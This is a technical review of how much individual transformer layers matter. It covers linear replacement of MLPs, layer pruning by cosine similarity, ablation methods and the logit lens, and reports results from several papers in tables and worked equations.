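Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced single MLPs in six language models with linear maps fitted on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives the smallest and largest rise in perplexity across each model's layers.

| Model | Cheapest layer | Rise | Most expensive layer | Rise |
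|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 8 | 1.6% | 23 | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 5 | 0.38% | 31 | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 2 | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3.1% | 6 | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 2 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10 | 1.9% | 0 | 513% |

Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models, so the layers that are easiest and hardest to linearise may be among those not tested. In Pythia-2.8B, where Balogh tested every layer, replacing any single MLP from layer 7 to layer 15 with a linear map makes the model less than 4 percent worse. Balogh suspects that GPT-2 is easier to linearise because its MLPs run after attention instead of alongside it, but has not tested this separately.

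The results for individual layers do not always replicate. For layer 2 of Pythia-160M, Balogh's percentage corresponds to a perplexity increase of about 53 points, and Whipp measured 56. For layer 0, the figures are about 8 and 52. Balogh and Whipp fitted and evaluated their maps on different amounts and lengths of text, and some layers are evidently sensitive to such choices.

A high R² does not guarantee a cheap replacement either, as Whipp's results show:

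| MLP | R² | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| llama-160m, layer 1 | 0.47 | 19 |

One likely reason is that R² ignores the size of the update, which can be very large in the first layers. Leaving averages aside, suppose an update is orthogonal to the stream and five times as long. If the linear map has an R² of 0.96, the error is about 20 percent of the new stream's length. If the update is only a tenth as long as the stream, the error is about 8 percent even with an R² of 0.3. A strongly non-linear MLP in the middle of a model can therefore be safer to replace than a nearly linear one at the start.

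The model may also depend heavily on a small part of the output. When Whipp added the 16 feature products to the linear map for layer 0 of llama-160m, R² rose by 0.002, about a twentieth of the variance the map had left unexplained, but the increase in perplexity shrank from 76 to 43.

If a linear map can replace an MLP with little loss in performance, that does not prove the MLP is linear, because removing the MLP might have done little harm too. Balogh does not report the effect of removal alone. Salfati's results for the last layer of Mistral 7B allow a rough comparison. Skipping only the MLP raised perplexity by 3.05, and replacing its output with the average output raised it by 4.51. Replacing the whole layer, including attention, with a linear map raised it by only 1.71, with 6.3 million weights instead of 218 million. In this layer, the linear map therefore carries information that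 the model uses.

### Which tokens need the non-linear part?

For each token, Balogh computed how much the prediction loss rises when the linear map replaces the MLP. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the loss barely rises for most tokens but rises sharply for a small minority. The median rise is 0.003. At the 95th percentile it is 0.45, which means the model gives the correct next token 64 percent of the probability it gave with the original MLP.

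The words for which the nonlinearity mattered most varied between texts, although at first they seemed to be function words such as "the" and "of". Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the linear map did clearly worse than the MLP on average, then looked at the same tokens in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 tokens that appeared often enough, the linear map was still clearly worse for only 47, and it was better than the MLP for 40. The correlation between the tokens' results in the two sets of articles was 0.04. On passages of fiction it was −0.06.

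Balogh concludes that whether a token needs non-linear processing depends on context. The evidence that a fixed list of words can't predict this is strong, but nobody can yet say which contexts matter. Balogh trained simple classifiers to predict from the MLP's input whether a token would need the full MLP. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier for the last layer scored 0.609 with the full input, 0.605 with only the contextual part, and 0.567 with only the token's embedding. A classifier that used only the type of token scored 0.607, so these scores do not separate the effect of context from that of word class very well.

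Even a weak classifier can be useful when most tokens are easy. Applied to one layer of GPT-2 Medium at a time, it could send between a quarter and a half of the tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1 percent.

### Why several replacements fail together

Balogh reports that replacing any single MLP from layer 2 to layer 15 of GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by 2.5 percent or less. If these increases were independent, replacing twelve of the MLPs would raise perplexity by at most about 34 percent, since $1.025^{12} \approx 1.34$. When Balogh replaced the MLPs of layers 4 to 15 together, perplexity rose by 246 percent. Salfati's five replacements in Mistral 7B failed in the same way, raising perplexity by 151.

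To see what goes wrong, write $\tilde f_l$ for what layer $l$ computes in the modified model and $\tilde h_l$ for the stream it now receives. The update differs from the original one by

$$\tilde f_l(\tilde h_l) - f_l(h_l) = \left[\tilde f_l(\tilde h_l) - f_l(\tilde h_l)\right] + \left[f_l(\tilde h_l) - f_l(h_l)\right]$$

The first bracket is the linear substitute's error, which is zero in unreplaced layers. The second is the change that the altered input would cause in the original layer's output. The skip connections carry both forward unchanged, so the deviations from all layers add up in the final stream.

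The first bracket also tends to grow with every replacement, because a map is reliable only on inputs like those it was fitted on. In the earlier example, the map that returns its input unchanged was perfect for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. If earlier errors lower these inputs to −1, 0 and 1, the original function returns 0, 0 and 1, but the map returns −1, 0 and 1, and its R² falls from 1 to −0.5.

Salfati offers the same two explanations, but the fall in R² from 0.94 to 0.60 over the five replacements is weaker evidence for them than it seems. In the intact model, R² is 0.93 at the last layer and 0.64 at layer 25. If the five replaced layers were the last five, R² would have fallen even if their inputs hadn't changed.

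*From Layers to Submodules* (Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, between three ways of compressing Llama-3.2-3B by a quarter. The original model's perplexity, averaged over three kinds of text, is about 12. Replacing a continuous run of layers with one linear map raised it to 26.1. Replacing each attention and MLP sublayer in such a run with its own linear map raised it to 32.0. When the separate maps could go anywhere in the model, it was 24.2. Within a continuous run, a single map therefore worked better than a chain of maps, as one would expect if errors build up along the chain. Shopkhoev and colleagues also avoid the chain by fitting one matrix for all the layers they remove.

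### Fine-tuning after replacement

Further training lets the remaining layers adapt to the changed stream. Balogh replaced the MLPs of layers 10 to 13 in GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps, then trained the rest of the model on 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The paper's main result is that this model had 10.2 percent lower perplexity than the original. But training on Wikipedia text improves predictions on Wikipedia text even without the linear maps, so the model should be compared with one that received the same training and kept its MLPs.

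| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four MLPs replaced, no further training | +17.9% |
| Four MLPs replaced, 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| Four MLPs replaced, longer training | −13.5% |
| All MLPs intact, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Learned mixture of linear map and MLP in the four layers | −17.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning beats the purely linear version even after longer training, so the results don't support Balogh's description of the four MLPs as "actively harmful". The mixture beats ordinary fine-tuning, but it keeps all four MLPs and trains small gates that weight their outputs against those of the linear maps. On average, the maps get about 64 percent of the weight. This suggests GPT-2 Medium can benefit from using its non-linearity more selectively, but it is a single experiment on one model, and perplexity on fiction was still 19.7 percent above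 the original.

Balogh also replaced MLPs one by one, training for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity was the same after five replacements as before the first, and 72 percent higher after twelve. The training probably offset part of the damage here too, since perplexity fell by 8.8 percent after the first replacement.

### Evidence from larger models

Whipp, Balogh and Salfati each worked alone, mostly on small or older models, the largest of which was Mistral 7B. Larger teams have also tested linear replacements in newer models, but they measured performance rather than the R² of every MLP.

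In five models of 3 to 8 billion weights, Cunegatti and colleagues replaced some attention sublayers first, then chose which MLPs to replace using the partly modified model, so that the choice would account for the changed stream. On average, replacing a quarter of the attention sublayers and a quarter of the MLPs raised perplexity to 2.4 times the original, and replacing three eighths of each raised it to 5.8 times.

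They also measured the contribution of each of the two kinds of map separately. The table shows perplexity on web text when a quarter of the sublayers are affected.

| Treatment | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11 | 20 |
| Sublayers removed | 10,100 | 92 |
| Linear maps for attention only | 9,520 | 54 |
| Linear maps for MLPs only | 23 | 48 |
| Linear maps for both | 22 | 43 |

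Removing MLPs from the Llama model broke it completely, while replacing them with linear maps doubled its perplexity. The removed MLPs therefore had a linear part that the model needed and a non-linear part that still mattered. Linear maps for attention stopped improving at 256 directions, but those for MLPs kept improving up to the full width of the stream.

The largest model in these experiments is Llama 3.1 70B, in which Erdogan and colleagues changed only attention. They first compressed the model to 4-bit weights, after which it averaged 76.0 percent on eight benchmarks.

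| Attention sublayers affected, out of 80 | Average after removal | Average after linear replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| 48 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| 54 | 48.3 | 65.4 |

Replacing 32 sublayers with linear maps doesn't lower the model's benchmark scores, but removing them lowers the scores very little, so this result mainly shows that the model hardly needs those sublayers for these benchmarks. The linear maps become important when 54 sublayers are replaced, where they prevent more than half of the drop that removal causes.

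Replacing whole layers is much harder. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 70.2 to 67.2 percent with four of the 32 layers replaced, to 59.3 with eight and to 50.4 with twelve. Removing eight layers instead lowered it to 40.2 percent, so the linear part of those layers provided much of their contribution, but not all of it. Erdogan and colleagues left the MLPs of the 70B model intact, and how linear those MLPs are is still an open question.

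## Does a small update mean that the layer matters little?

Many papers treat a layer as redundant if the residual stream is nearly the same before and after it. Some models can lose a quarter of their layers on this basis and still do almost as well on certain multiple-choice tests, but the same models often do much worse at mathematics and at writing text. Choosing layers by similarity also often removes the wrong ones, because a small update can have a large effect if it points in a direction the model is sensitive to.

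### Removing the layers that change the stream least

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by how far it turns the stream. Their Block Influence is one minus the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer, averaged over tokens $t$:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_t \cos(h_{l,t},\, h_{l+1,t})$$

They delete the lowest-scoring layers without further training. They reason that the later layers of a pre-norm model make relatively small updates, so removing one should change little. The table shows the results of removing 9 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B.

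| Test | 7B, original | 7B, shortened | 13B, original | 13B, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (summarising news) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| CMNLI (does one Chinese sentence follow from another?) | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |

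Averaged over 13 tests, the two shortened models kept 86 and 92 percent of their original scores. These averages overstate how much ability the models kept. On CMNLI, which has three possible answers, both models scored at about chance before any layers were removed, so removing layers could hardly lower their scores. The shortened 7B model can barely write summaries. In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8 to 41, although the MMLU score did not fall.

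In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found the run of consecutive layers across which the residual stream's direction changed least. They deleted that run and passed its input directly to the next remaining layer. Then they trained the shortened model on a few hundred million tokens of web text, a step they call healing.

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came when 45 to 55 percent of the layers were gone in the Llama 2 models, about 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could therefore lose roughly half of its 80 layers before accuracy collapsed, which is the strongest support for the view that layers with small updates are redundant. Gromov and colleagues suggest that either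 training makes poor use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers store most of the knowledge that these tests require.

Mathematics was much less robust to losing layers. Llama 2 70B did worse on the GSM8K word problems as soon as it lost any layers, and the same was true on HellaSwag. Because GSM8K requires the model to write out its reasoning, Gromov and colleagues considered whether the length of the answers caused the drop. But when the model also wrote out its reasoning on MMLU, its accuracy still stayed flat over a range of layer removals, so they suspect that the deeper layers matter for reasoning itself.

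Removing layers seems to be especially harmful to models that write long chains of thought. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even very few layers can destroy the benefit these models get from reasoning for longer, while their scores on knowledge tests remain stable. The shortened models repeated themselves in loops and reflected less on their own answers. A small amount of fine-tuning recovered little of what was lost.

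A badly damaged model can still do well on multiple-choice tests, because it only has to rank the correct option above the others. Prediction loss on web text is more sensitive. In Gromov and colleagues' healed models, it rose with the number of layers removed, without flat stretches or sudden jumps.

Researchers still infer redundancy from similarity. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) chooses which layers to remove by comparing the streams of all pairs of layers. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) describe late layers whose similarity to their neighbours is above 95 percent as "idle". But if the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is 0.95, the layer could have added an update orthogonal to the input stream and about a third as long.

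### Skipping and swapping single layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models in turn, and also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Except when the first or last layers were changed, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of the original models' top predictions without further training. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations doesn't matter much.

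Even 95 percent is less impressive when a model writes a long answer. If each token independently has a 95 percent chance of staying the same, the chance that 50 in a row all do is only 8 percent. Many changes would be harmless, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. Men and colleagues suspect that accumulated errors explain why their shortened models did so badly at generating text.

Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in all eight models. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the model receives inputs unlike any it was trained on. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2. The first and last layers also tend to make large updates, so similarity is a correct sign of their importance.

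Lad and colleagues suggest that models are robust because skip connections let them combine many fairly independent paths, so that losing one does limited damage. They also propose that models go through four stages:

- Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
- Feature engineering: the next layers work out properties of the text that may be useful later, with little progress towards a particular next token.
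- Prediction ensembling: from about the middle, many neurons jointly raise the probability of plausible next tokens. These neurons are most common about 85 percent of the way through the model.
- Residual sharpening: the last layers adjust the prediction, largely through neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens.

Lad and colleagues present these stages as a hypothesis, and they warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that individual tokens may follow a different course. Their proposal contrasts with Shao and colleagues' account, in which many late layers are idle. A layer could change the stream only slightly and still help turn information already there into a prediction.

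Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, also tested whether one layer can replace another by copying its weights into the other's position. In GPT-2 Medium, this barely changed the predictions for any of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers except the first. The result suggests that neighbouring layers in this model do similar things, but a model may still need several such layers.

### A 5 percent update that decides a prediction

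The logits show most directly how a small update can matter. Let $n$ be the final normalised stream, and let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the vectors by which the unembedding matrix scores two candidate tokens, A and B. The gap between their logits is

$$z_A - z_B = (u_A - u_B) \cdot n$$

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, RMS normalisation gives $n$ a length of $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ if all gains are 1. Suppose that $u_A - u_B$ has length 1, and that the last layer adds an update 5 percent as long as the stream, in exactly this direction. The logit gap then changes by

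$$0.05 \times 64 \times 1 = 3.2$$

Under the softmax, the ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of the logit gap, so the update multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{3.2}$, or about 25. If the two tokens were equally likely before and all others have negligible probability, A now has a probability of about 96 percent.

The effect depends entirely on the direction. The table compares three updates of the same length.

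| Direction of the update | Cosine between old and new stream | Change in logit gap | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the stream itself | 1 | 0 | none |
| Random | 0.999 | about ±0.05 | about 5% |
| Along $u_A - u_B$ | 0.999 | 3.2 | 25-fold |

An update along the stream has no effect because normalisation removes it. An update in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $u_A - u_B$, so its effect is about 64 times smaller than that of an update in the best direction. Block Influence gives the random update and the best one the same score because both turn the stream by the same angle.

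Earlier layers have a weaker direct effect if the stream grows after them. If the stream triples in length, the same update is only 1.7 percent as long as the final stream and multiplies the odds by about 3 instead of 25. But an earlier layer can also act through later ones. For example, a slight change to an attention query may move a head's attention to a different token, so the head copies different information.

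*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) proves that the layer that turns the residual stream least can be essential to every answer. For any data set of distinct inputs and any small number $\epsilon$, the paper constructs a transformer that answers every question correctly, but gets every answer wrong if one particular layer is removed. That layer has a cosine score of just $\epsilon$, the lowest of any layer. Later layers amplify its tiny update, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer. The proof rules out any general guarantee that small updates are unimportant, but it does not show how often trained models behave this way.

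### Three ways for a layer to matter

A layer can matter because it changes the residual stream, changes the output, or writes something that later layers use, and each of these needs a different test.

| Way to matter | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the stream | Relative update size, cosine similarity or Block Influence | Whether the rest of the model is sensitive to the change |
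| Changes the output | Remove the layer and measure predictions or accuracy | Effects on other tasks, and work that other layers take over |
| Feeds later layers | Skip the layer and compare the updates of later layers | Whether the altered updates affect the output |

The pruning papers measure how much a layer changes the residual stream and infer from this how much it changes the model's output. The inference is reliable only if the two changes correspond closely in trained models.

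### How well does similarity predict the damage?

Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten data sets. They compared each layer's rank by cosine similarity with its rank by how much accuracy fell when it was removed. The similarity rank was wrong in 93.8 percent of cases.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because the comparison covers 28 layers per model and even an excellent method would rarely get the exact rank right. Random guessing would be wrong 96.4 percent of the time. The more informative figure is the 53.6 percent of cases in which similarity was substantially wrong.

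The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy when it is removed was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The correlations are negative because removing layers that turn the stream more tends to reduce accuracy more. The cosine score accounts for about 21, 5 and 2 percent of the variation, respectively. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers. These layers are obviously important, and similarity correctly identifies them as such, so including them would probably strengthen the correlations. But similarity helps little in choosing among the middle layers of Mistral and OLMo.

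OLMo's layer 16 is the clearest example. It barely changes the direction of the residual stream, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66 percent across the ten data sets, and reduced it to chance level on a set of difficult science questions.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41 percent on a mathematics data set but by only about 1 percent on a programming one. Without layer 23, Mistral did about 25 percent better on the mathematics set and 6 percent worse on the programming one. Cosine scores, by contrast, hardly varied between tasks. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) similarly concludes that which layers seem redundant depends on the text and the measure of success that researchers use to choose them. A layer that seems unnecessary when judged by perplexity may still be important for reasoning.

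The claim that reasoning needs all the deeper layers deserves caution, because Gromov and colleagues chose layers by similarity and may have removed some that were especially important for reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues chose the layers whose removal reduced accuracy least on the task's training questions. Llama 3 8B then kept its accuracy above 75 percent on HellaSwag with 22 percent of its layers removed. GSM8K accuracy barely fell after two layers were removed. Mathematical performance is still fragile, but part of the immediate drop came from a poor choice of layers.

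Similarity is still a reasonable method when computing time is short. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3 8B, using each method to select a single set of layers for all eight tests. The original model averages 70.0 percent on these tests. The pruned model averaged 65.0 percent with their own method, calibrated on a mixture of training questions from the tests, compared with 60.1 percent with cosine similarity and 47.1 percent when layers were chosen by perplexity. When they calibrated their method on general web text instead, the average fell to 50.2 percent, well below cosine similarity. Their method also took more than four hours on average, compared with nine minutes for cosine similarity.

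Other recent comparisons find that similarity is a better guide to which layers can be removed in some models than in others. Garcia used a similarity measure called CKA, which compares how two layers arrange the same tokens relative to one another. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6 percent. Garcia also looked for layers that can be swapped with each other with little effect on the predictions, and removing a layer chosen this way raised perplexity by only 2.5 percent. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3 percent for CKA and 10.2 percent for the swapping method.

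*SimDiff* (2026) reports that choosing which layers to remove by cosine distance alone can make some models collapse. It adds two measures of how much a layer transforms its input, one of which gives extra weight to rare, large corrections, which an average can hide. If a layer turns the stream by 90 degrees at one token in 500 and leaves it unchanged at the rest, its Block Influence is only 0.002, even if that one change is essential.

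### Important information in a small part of the vector

If direction matters more than length, the parts of the stream that vary most may not be the ones that predictions depend on. Salfati's projection experiment in GPT-2 seems to show this, since perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441 even though the projection kept about 95 percent of the variance.

Salfati also looked for the directions in the residual stream midway through Mistral 7B that best predict the stream at the last layer. The 128 most predictive directions overlapped by 4 percent with the 128 along which the stream varies most. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 3 percent, so variance barely helps identify the predictive directions.

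But the projection experiment may exaggerate how much a small part of a typical stream matters. GPT-2's variance is extremely concentrated, perhaps because of a few exceptional tokens. If so, the eight directions that Salfati kept may capture those tokens well and ordinary tokens badly. The projection would then have removed much more than 5 percent of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

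Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, divides each layer's effect into two parts, one that can be predicted from the token's own stream and a remainder. For a given token, Yoo finds other tokens with similar streams, fits a simple map from their streams before the layer to those after it, and applies this map to the token. Each map is valid only for similar tokens, so the maps together can approximate a non-linear function, but they still work on each token separately.

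Yoo then replaced the layer's output with the map's prediction and let the remaining layers run as usual. The larger the map's error, the more the model's predictions tended to change. Yoo measured this relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.32 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.61 |
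| Pythia-1B | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.84 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.91 |

(Mamba models have no attention and carry information between tokens in another way.)

Yoo concludes that the functionally important computation is concentrated in the part that the maps miss. The correlations are compatible with this but don't establish it. Replacing the output with the prediction adds an error to the stream, and larger errors usually do more damage whatever they contain. Showing that the missed part is especially important would require comparing it with random errors of the same length. In one comparison, the correlation also fell from 0.80 where the maps' errors were small to 0.06 where they were large.

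### Late layers affect the prediction more than they affect one another

Csordás and colleagues tested directly whether later layers build on earlier ones. They ran a text through Llama 3.1 70B and recorded every layer's update. Then they ran it again without layer $s$ and compared the updates of each later layer $l$:

$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } l = \frac{\lVert f_l - \bar f_l \rVert}{\lVert f_l \rVert}$$

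Here $\bar f_l$ is the update of layer $l$ in the model without layer $s$. They took the largest effect over all tokens of ten GSM8K problems, so that a rarely needed layer would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers did, much more than skipping one in the second half. But the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the model's output probabilities. Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers do important but largely independent work, refining the prediction for the current token. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5 models and also found that models underuse their depth, though they caution that some of their measures are unstable.

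In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. This suggests that the other layers in the second half do not compute intermediate results for later tokens to use.

Some of this decline follows from the architecture. A layer's update at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in subsequent layers, so the last layer's updates can't reach them at all, and updates from the layers just before it have few chances to. This doesn't explain why the effect is already so weak around the middle of an 80-layer model, where dozens of attention sublayers remain.

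Late layers can also influence later text through the tokens they help choose, because each token a model generates becomes part of the input for its next prediction. Csordás and colleagues used fixed texts, so their experiment excluded this effect. It could help explain why removing late layers damages written calculations even though those layers pass on few intermediate results inside the model.

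Csordás and colleagues also measured direct dependence by subtracting one layer's update from the input of a single later layer while leaving everything else unchanged. They found strong links between scattered pairs of layers, which were often far apart. Such links would be hard to find by comparing the residual stream at neighbouring layers. The links alone don't show whether models use them to combine intermediate results into deeper computations.

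### What removal does to the remaining layers

Removing a layer is the most direct test of whether it affects the output, but any damage can come from losing the information the layer would have added or from giving the remaining layers inputs unlike those they learned to process.

Suppose a layer adds the same vector of length 10 at every token, plus a vector of length 1 that depends on the token. Skipping the layer removes both. If later layers rely on the constant vector, they may fail even if the varying vector is useless. Replacing the update with its average over many tokens would keep the constant vector and remove only the varying one.

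Interpretability researchers call such interventions ablation. Skipping a layer is zero ablation, because it replaces the layer's update with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. Mean ablation substitutes the layer's average output instead, and resample ablation substitutes its output on a different text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) asks how well the model could have done without the component if nothing else changed, so its method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that gives the lowest loss.

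The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to find the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that could still do a given task. It had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation. But in Salfati's test of the last MLP in Mistral 7B, mean ablation did more harm than skipping. The usual argument for mean ablation, that it disrupts later layers less, doesn't apply there because no layers follow that MLP.

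Removal can also make a layer look less important than it is. If either of two layers is enough to produce the right answer, the model still gets it right with one removed, but gets it wrong with both removed. In some models, other components also change their output to compensate after an ablation, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can raise or lower the importance of another, so the damage from removing several layers isn't simply the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

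Healing makes it even harder to judge what a layer did in the original model. Gromov and colleagues tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring similarity. Before healing, this worked much worse than their main method, but afterwards the two were about equal. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers at random, and after healing these models were competitive with models whose layers were removed based on similarity or accuracy. A healed model's good score is therefore evidence that the remaining layers can be trained to work without the missing ones, not that the missing ones did nothing.

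The choice of which layers to remove mattered again when Hinostroza and colleagues removed half of them. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the healed models scored 42.2 when the layers were chosen by accuracy, 31.2 by cosine similarity and 20.5 at random.

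## What can be read from the middle of the network because updates are small?

If layers change the residual stream only slightly, the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into a next-token prediction, should also work on the stream from a middle layer. The logit lens uses the matrix this way to get a prediction from a middle layer. It works well near the end of a model but much less well in earlier layers. Halfway through Mistral 7B, its prediction matches the model's final one only 5.5 percent of the time, while a small trained readout at the same point matches it 30.2 percent of the time. The middle of the network therefore holds more information about the final prediction than the unembedding can decode.

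### Why neighbouring layers share coordinates

Two layers share a coordinate system if the same direction in the stream means the same thing at both. Layers in a network without skip connections don't have to share one. One layer could shuffle the entries of its output, the next layer's weights could undo the shuffle, and the predictions would be the same. A researcher who had found the direction for plural nouns at one layer would then have to search for it again at the next.

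A layer that can only add to the stream needs a large update to rearrange it. Turning the stream by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length takes an update $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times as long as the stream, which is 1.41 times for a quarter turn. An update 0.2 times as long as the stream can turn it by at most about 11.5 degrees. If $w$ is the direction for plural nouns and the layer adds $f$ to the stream $h$, the reading $w \cdot h$ changes by exactly $w \cdot f$, so it stays the same unless $f$ has a component along $w$.

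Weight decay probably helps too, because it penalises the squares of the weights. The penalty is 1 for one change of size 1 but only 0.1 in total for ten changes of size 0.1, which favours many small steps.

Small updates add up over many layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the covariance matrices of the stream at every pair of layers in Pythia 12B. Once they removed two outlier dimensions that dominated the comparison, the similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. In many models, the final layer also changed the covariance sharply. Neighbouring layers thus have nearly the same coordinates, but those of the first and last layers may differ.

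### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from 2020 and needs no training:

1. Run a text through the model and record the stream $h_l$ at the chosen layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a logit for each token.
4. Apply the softmax and list the most probable tokens.

The full model computes its logits from the same vector plus the remaining updates:

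$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l) \qquad \text{full model: } W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} f_k\Big)$$

The logit lens sets all remaining updates to zero, which is a good approximation only if those updates barely change the direction of the stream or mostly strengthen what is already there.

In the 48-layer GPT-2, the results usually approach the final prediction gradually and often get close well before the last layer. For example, in a test on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the lens shows "oreceptor" after "an aut" at some layers before it settles on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it first shows "million" and later a comma, which is also the model's incorrect final prediction.

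Whether the current token seems to vanish after the first layer depends on the measure. The lens output there already resembles the final prediction more than the input, but the input token often still ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, far above the bottom. In another text, the model had to repeat the word "plasma" from an earlier sentence, and the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the information somewhere in a form the lens could not read.

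Other models gave worse results. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token at more than half the layers was often the current token instead of a plausible next one.

The lens can be biased even when its results are readable. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages of the final predictions. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits by the same measure. One likely cause is that the updates from the remaining layers don't average to zero. The lens leaves out this average, which the model may use as a constant.

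### Missing information or a different format?

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. The lens's predictions began to approach the model's final ones only around the middle of the model, where the KL divergence between them started to fall and the overlap between their top five tokens rose sharply. At about the same depth, the updates start to align with the stream and skipping a layer stops having much effect on later tokens, which fits their view that the second half of the model mainly refines the prediction.

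The curves alone don't show what the first half of the network has computed, because they would look the same whether the early layers had no information about the next token or stored it in other coordinates. Salfati's experiment on Mistral 7B helps to separate these possibilities. Salfati attached a prediction head, made up of a normalisation and a matrix, at three of the 32 layers. The table shows how often the head's top token matched the full model's, first with the model's own final head, which amounts to the logit lens, and then after 500 training steps.

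| Layer | Untrained head | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

Training helps most at layer 15, where the coordinates have the most layers left to drift through before the output. The model did not change, so the additional matches come from information already in the stream or from a better default guess when the stream contains little usable information. Salfati used only about 8,000 tokens to train heads with more than 100 million weights each, so better training could probably extract more. Training on 866,000 tokens raised agreement to between 35 and 53 percent in three models, but it apparently also changed the models' own layers, so these figures don't measure how much information the original streams contained.

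*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap. In the middle layers, decoding accuracy was 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear map. The learned map also revealed one mechanism, which completes "best" with "worst", six layers earlier than the logit lens did.

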